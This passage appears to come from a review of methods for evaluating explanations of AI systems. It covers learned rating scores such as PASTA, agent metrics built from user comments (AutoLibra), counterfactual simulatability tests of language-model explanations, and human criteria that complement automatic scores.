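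The evidence that the new scores track human behaviour in general is weaker. The researchers compared 19 automatic measures with 10 human ones, and counted a match when a pair ranked the three systems in the same order or exactly the opposite order. Chance would produce about 63 matches in the 190 comparisons, and they found 62. They report that every match for their own scores pointed in the desired direction, but many of the human measures came from the same judgements, so these matches are not independent evidence.

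A score designed to penalise one fault can also reward another. A system that shows every sentence from all ten articles gets a perfect LocA, although the reader has about 40 sentences to search. In the 2020 study, a change to the training method raised LocA from 0.60 to 0.68, but the share of shown facts that annotators had chosen fell from 78% to 67%, so some of the gain may have come from showing more text. LocA is safer to use alongside a score that penalises irrelevant facts.

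*AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2025) automatically turns comments into scores for AI agents that do tasks such as browsing the web, but the method could suit explanations. One language model splits each comment into points and links them to what the agent did. Another groups similar points into metrics, each with a definition and examples of good and bad behaviour. A model then marks each of the agent's attempts as good, bad or not applicable on every metric.

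The researchers check the metrics by their coverage, which is the share of points in people's comments that match one of the model's marks. The best coverage ranged from 60% to 88% across four datasets, and was less than 5% worse on comments not used to create the metrics. Adding metrics raises coverage up to a point, but also produces more marks that no comment mentions. The procedure therefore picks the set of metrics with the fewest such marks among those within 1% of the best coverage. It can add metrics as agents improve and develop new faults, while keeping the old ones.

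People checked samples from three of the steps and accepted 90% to 95% of the results on average. They did not check the grouping step, where a rare but serious complaint could disappear into a broad metric. Most of the comments came from five of the paper's authors, so the metrics may miss what ordinary users would complain about.

### Training a program to predict ratings

In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (AAAI 2026), Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues collected ratings of explanations for image classifiers. They then trained a program to predict the ratings and called its output the PASTA-score.

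The researchers used 1,000 images and 20 explanation methods, which an earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024), describes in more detail. The images came in equal numbers from four collections: one of indoor scenes, one of everyday objects and animals, one of monuments, and one of only cats, dogs and cars. Fourteen of the methods produced heatmaps. The other six explained the label through concepts the model had detected, such as a beak or a wheel.

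Twenty-four people rated the explanations after training that a psychologist helped design. Each explanation received ratings from five of them on six questions. The 24 raters gave about 633,000 ratings in total, or roughly 26,000 each, so the dataset covers many explanations but very few people.

To predict a rating, the program first uses an existing model that relates pictures to text. This model turns the image, with the heatmap laid over it, into a list of numbers. For concepts, the program fills in a sentence template and has the same model convert the sentence. A small neural network then takes the numbers and the label and predicts the most common of the five ratings. During training, it tries to minimise a combined penalty:

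penalty = α × dissimilarity + β × average squared error + γ × ranking error

The researchers choose the weights α, β and γ. The ranking term penalises the network for putting explanations in the wrong order, even if each predicted rating is nearly right.

They tested the program on images and explanation methods that were not in its training data, which is the right test for a developer with a new method. The table covers one of the four versions they tried and gives its rank correlations with the most common rating.

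| Question | Program | Individual rater |
|---|---|---|
| Does it match how I would explain the label? | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Can it be trusted? | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Is it easy to understand? | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Could people of any background understand it? | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| How much did it change after a slight change to the image? | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| How much did it change after a strong change to the image? | 0.20 | 0.79 |

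The raters' figures are too high, because each rater's own answer helped decide which answer was most common. Five people answering at random on a five-point scale would each match the most common answer about 46% of the time, instead of 20%. Comparing each rater with the other four would be fairer. But the program's correlations are low in any case, and too low on the last four questions for it to replace people.

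*AutoMetrics* (2025) describes a method for scoring AI outputs in general that needs fewer than 100 pieces of human feedback. It uses regression to combine existing metrics with newly generated criteria. A regression on so little data can easily fit chance patterns, as the one with seven counterfactual metrics probably did, so any score made this way needs testing on new ratings.

### When a score copies the raters' mistakes

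The PASTA program takes the image, the explanation and the label as input but never runs the classifier, so its score can't measure faithfulness any better than the raters could. Kazmierczak and colleagues therefore plot it against a separate faithfulness score. People would probably like an explanation with a high PASTA-score and low faithfulness, but they shouldn't believe it.

The choice of question makes this worse, because the researchers' applications all used the version trained on the first question, which asks whether the explanation matches the rater's own. A faithful heatmap for the husky classifier that relies on snow would probably score badly, since most people would explain the label by pointing to the dog. A developer who picked a heatmap with a higher score could hide the classifier's fault.

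An experiment with an explanation method called RISE shows what happens when a developer pursues the score. RISE hides random parts of an image and gives more weight to the versions for which the classifier still favours the label. The researchers mixed in the PASTA-score:

weight = λ × PASTA-score + (1 − λ) × classifier's score for the label

For a photograph that the classifier labelled "home or hotel", the results were:

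| λ | PASTA-score | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.13 | 0.098 |
| 0.7 | 4.19 | 0.087 |
| 1 | 4.32 | 0.033 |

With λ at 1, the predicted rating rose by only 0.19 points, while faithfulness fell by two-thirds. The heatmap highlighted regions that the original had not and left out some that it had. In a second example, faithfulness barely changed (0.069 to 0.067), so a large loss isn't inevitable.

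The researchers argue that the score can make explanations more appealing without making them less faithful. When they used it to choose an explanation method for each image, average faithfulness was 0.063, compared with 0.058 across all the methods. But faithfulness was measured as a correlation, and both values are close to zero, so there was little faithfulness that the score could have reduced.

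Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge that the score may reproduce the raters' biases. Taking the most common of five ratings removes one person's bias but keeps any bias that most of the raters share. For example, the researchers noticed that the score favours large heatmaps. If the raters took a large patch of colour as a sign of a thorough explanation, the program would have learned to favour large patches too, and developers who tuned their methods to the score would produce larger and larger ones.

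Researchers could check for such habits before releasing a learned score. They could enlarge a heatmap without changing its centre, or replace it with a placebo (a heatmap from another image), and see whether the score goes up. If the placebo scored well, that would show a problem with the learned score, even if it correlated highly with the original raters' judgments.

### Measuring what an explanation leads people to expect

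A person's mental model of a system matters partly because it shapes what they expect the system to do next. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to build a score called counterfactual simulatability. A person reads a model's answer and explanation for one question, then predicts the model's answers to related questions.

In one example, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly was hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it wasn't. The explanation was sensible, but it gave a false idea of how GPT-4 would answer the question about pork belly.

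The researchers use two measures:

precision = correct predictions / questions for which the explanation implies an answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between those questions

Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. These answers are invented:

| New question | Answer the explanation implies | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can sparrows fly? | Yes | Yes |
| Can parrots fly? | Yes | Yes |
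| Can penguins fly? | Yes | No |
| Can bats fly? | None | Yes |

The question about bats doesn't count, so precision is 2/3. One way to measure similarity is to divide the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words across the two. Ignoring "can", each pair shares one word out of three, so similarity is 1/3 and generality is 2/3.

The model's correct answer about penguins still lowers the precision score, because precision measures whether the explanation predicts the model's answers, not whether those answers are correct. An explanation that applied only to eagles might have perfect precision but would tell the reader very little, so the researchers also measure generality.

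Chen and colleagues had language models write ten related questions for each explanation of a yes-or-no answer. Crowdworkers then judged what the explanation implied. Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, compared with 50% by chance. Both models are now old, but the method works with any model that answers questions.

Precision was almost unrelated to plausibility, with an average rank correlation of 0.02 across four explanations of each answer. Both measures were noisy. Plausibility ratings had a correlation of about 0.38 between annotators, and precision came from only a few questions. But even if precision had a reliability of only 0.2, a true correlation of 0.5 would have appeared as about 0.14. Training a model to write explanations that people find convincing is therefore unlikely to make its behaviour easier to predict.

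The researchers also tested whether language models could replace the people making the predictions. On the yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other (kappa 0.49, compared with 0.50), while GPT-3.5 did worse (0.34). On a second task, choosing which of two replies people would prefer, GPT-4's agreement with people was 0.30, compared with 0.27 between people. Matching people is a low standard here because they agreed so little with each other.

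For the second task, GPT-4 made the predictions instead of people, although it was also one of the two models being tested. It might have predicted its own answers partly by working them out again rather than relying on the explanation. That could partly explain why its precision on that task was 92% to 93%, compared with 85% to 86% for GPT-3.5. It can't be the whole reason, because GPT-4 also did better on the yes-or-no questions, where people made the predictions. Using a different model to make the predictions would still be safer.

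This method leaves out beliefs that people bring with them. Annotators disagreed about what they could infer from some explanations, such as whether a comparison of monkeys' and humans' lifespans implied anything about turtles and sharks. The researchers therefore told them to count only answers that followed from the explanation, allowing for some common sense. This makes the score more consistent, but it would not have revealed that listeners wrongly thought the music recommender used lyrics, which none of its explanations implied.

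### Predicting summaries and medical advice

Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary, so *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) breaks each explanation into small points. If an explanation is that a news summary should give the key event and include a quotation, readers can expect both in the model's summary of another article that has them. Precision is the share of these points that appear in the new output, so it is 0.5 if the summary gives the event but no quotation.

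In the test with human annotators, GPT-4 Turbo's precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries and 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions. Generality was about 0.5 for summaries and 0.2 to 0.26 for medical suggestions. On summaries, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other (average kappa 0.61, compared with 0.54). On medical suggestions, its agreement with them was slightly lower than their agreement with each other (0.65, compared with 0.74).

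The high precision for summaries may be weak evidence of the explanations' quality, because most people would expect a news summary to give the key event without being told. The researchers could have measured how many of the same points readers predicted with no explanation, or checked the summaries against an explanation written for a different article. Without such a baseline, a model can get a high score by stating the obvious. The instructions encouraged this by telling the model to keep its explanations of summaries abstract.

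The low precision for medical suggestions is also hard to interpret, partly because GPT-4 Turbo broke down only 57% of the medical explanations correctly, compared with 96% of those for summaries. New details can also change what counts as good advice. Limpijankit and colleagues give the example of someone with chest pain during exercise who then mentions a new high-caffeine supplement. A model that now advises stopping the supplement has good reason to depart from its earlier explanation.

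### Human criteria that complement automatic scores

A researcher can also keep the automatic scores and choose human criteria that test what those scores leave out. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach in a study with 12 raters, reprinted in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Its method, CLUE, explains why a model is unsure about a claim by finding passages that agree or conflict and having the model refer to them.

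| Automatic score | Nearest human criterion |
|---|---|
| How many of the selected passages the explanation mentions | Coverage of everything important |
| How much it mentions outside that selection | No irrelevant or repeated information |
| Whether it fits the model's verdict | No contradiction of the claim or evidence |
| Whether it mentions words that affect the model's uncertainty | None |
| None | Helpfulness for checking the claim |

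The fourth score measures faithfulness. The researchers insert a random word into the input, record how much the model's uncertainty changes, and check whether the new explanation mentions the word. Faithful explanations should mention inserted words more often when those words affect the uncertainty than when they don't. Raters couldn't judge this because they never saw the model's uncertainty change.

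Each rater ranked three explanations for each of ten claims. One explanation came from a simple prompt and the other two came from two versions of CLUE, the second of which also steers the model's attention towards the selected passages. In total, the raters produced 120 sets of rankings on each criterion, covering 120 explanations.

Measuring coverage with both an automatic score and human rankings was useful. Steering raised the automatic score from 0.33 to 0.44 on health claims and from 0.20 to 0.28 on the other claims. But people's average ranking for coverage improved only from 1.775 to 1.758, a total of two places over 120 rankings. A developer with only the automatic score would have thought that readers were getting much more of what they needed.

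Other conclusions from the human study are weaker. Sun and colleagues report that raters put a CLUE explanation first about twice as often as the simple one, but two of the three explanations came from CLUE, so random choices would also produce a 2:1 ratio. For overall quality, the shares were 68% for CLUE and 33% for the simple explanation. CLUE's share was higher for avoiding irrelevant information, at 76%.

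The researchers also see a mild trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility, because the steered version was more faithful but ranked slightly lower for overall quality. That difference was again only two places in total, and people ranked the steered version higher for helpfulness. Raters also agreed very little, with 18 of the 20 agreement figures below 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. There were too few raters, even if the criteria were good.

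### What each route keeps and loses

| Starting point | What the score keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | The particular fault and a reason to fix it | Other faults, and how much this one matters to most users |
| Ratings | A rough prediction of what similar raters would prefer | Their reasons, and whether the explanation is faithful |
| Mental models | Whether the explanation predicts the system's behaviour | Beliefs that don't follow from the explanation, and whether people would use it |

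The complaint about two players shows why these losses matter. A completeness score would flag the missing answer. A program trained on ratings might give that output a low score, but the developer wouldn't know whether the problem was the missing player, the missing explanation or the writing. A prediction test might even give the system a high score if its explanation made clear that it would answer for only one player, because the user could then predict the fault despite still missing half of the answer.

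Developers can combine these methods by using comments to choose related questions for a prediction test, such as questions about two people, places or dates. They can then use ratings to check whether fixing a fault makes any difference to users. They should keep some comments and ratings out of the design, because a score will nearly always look good on the examples used to design it.
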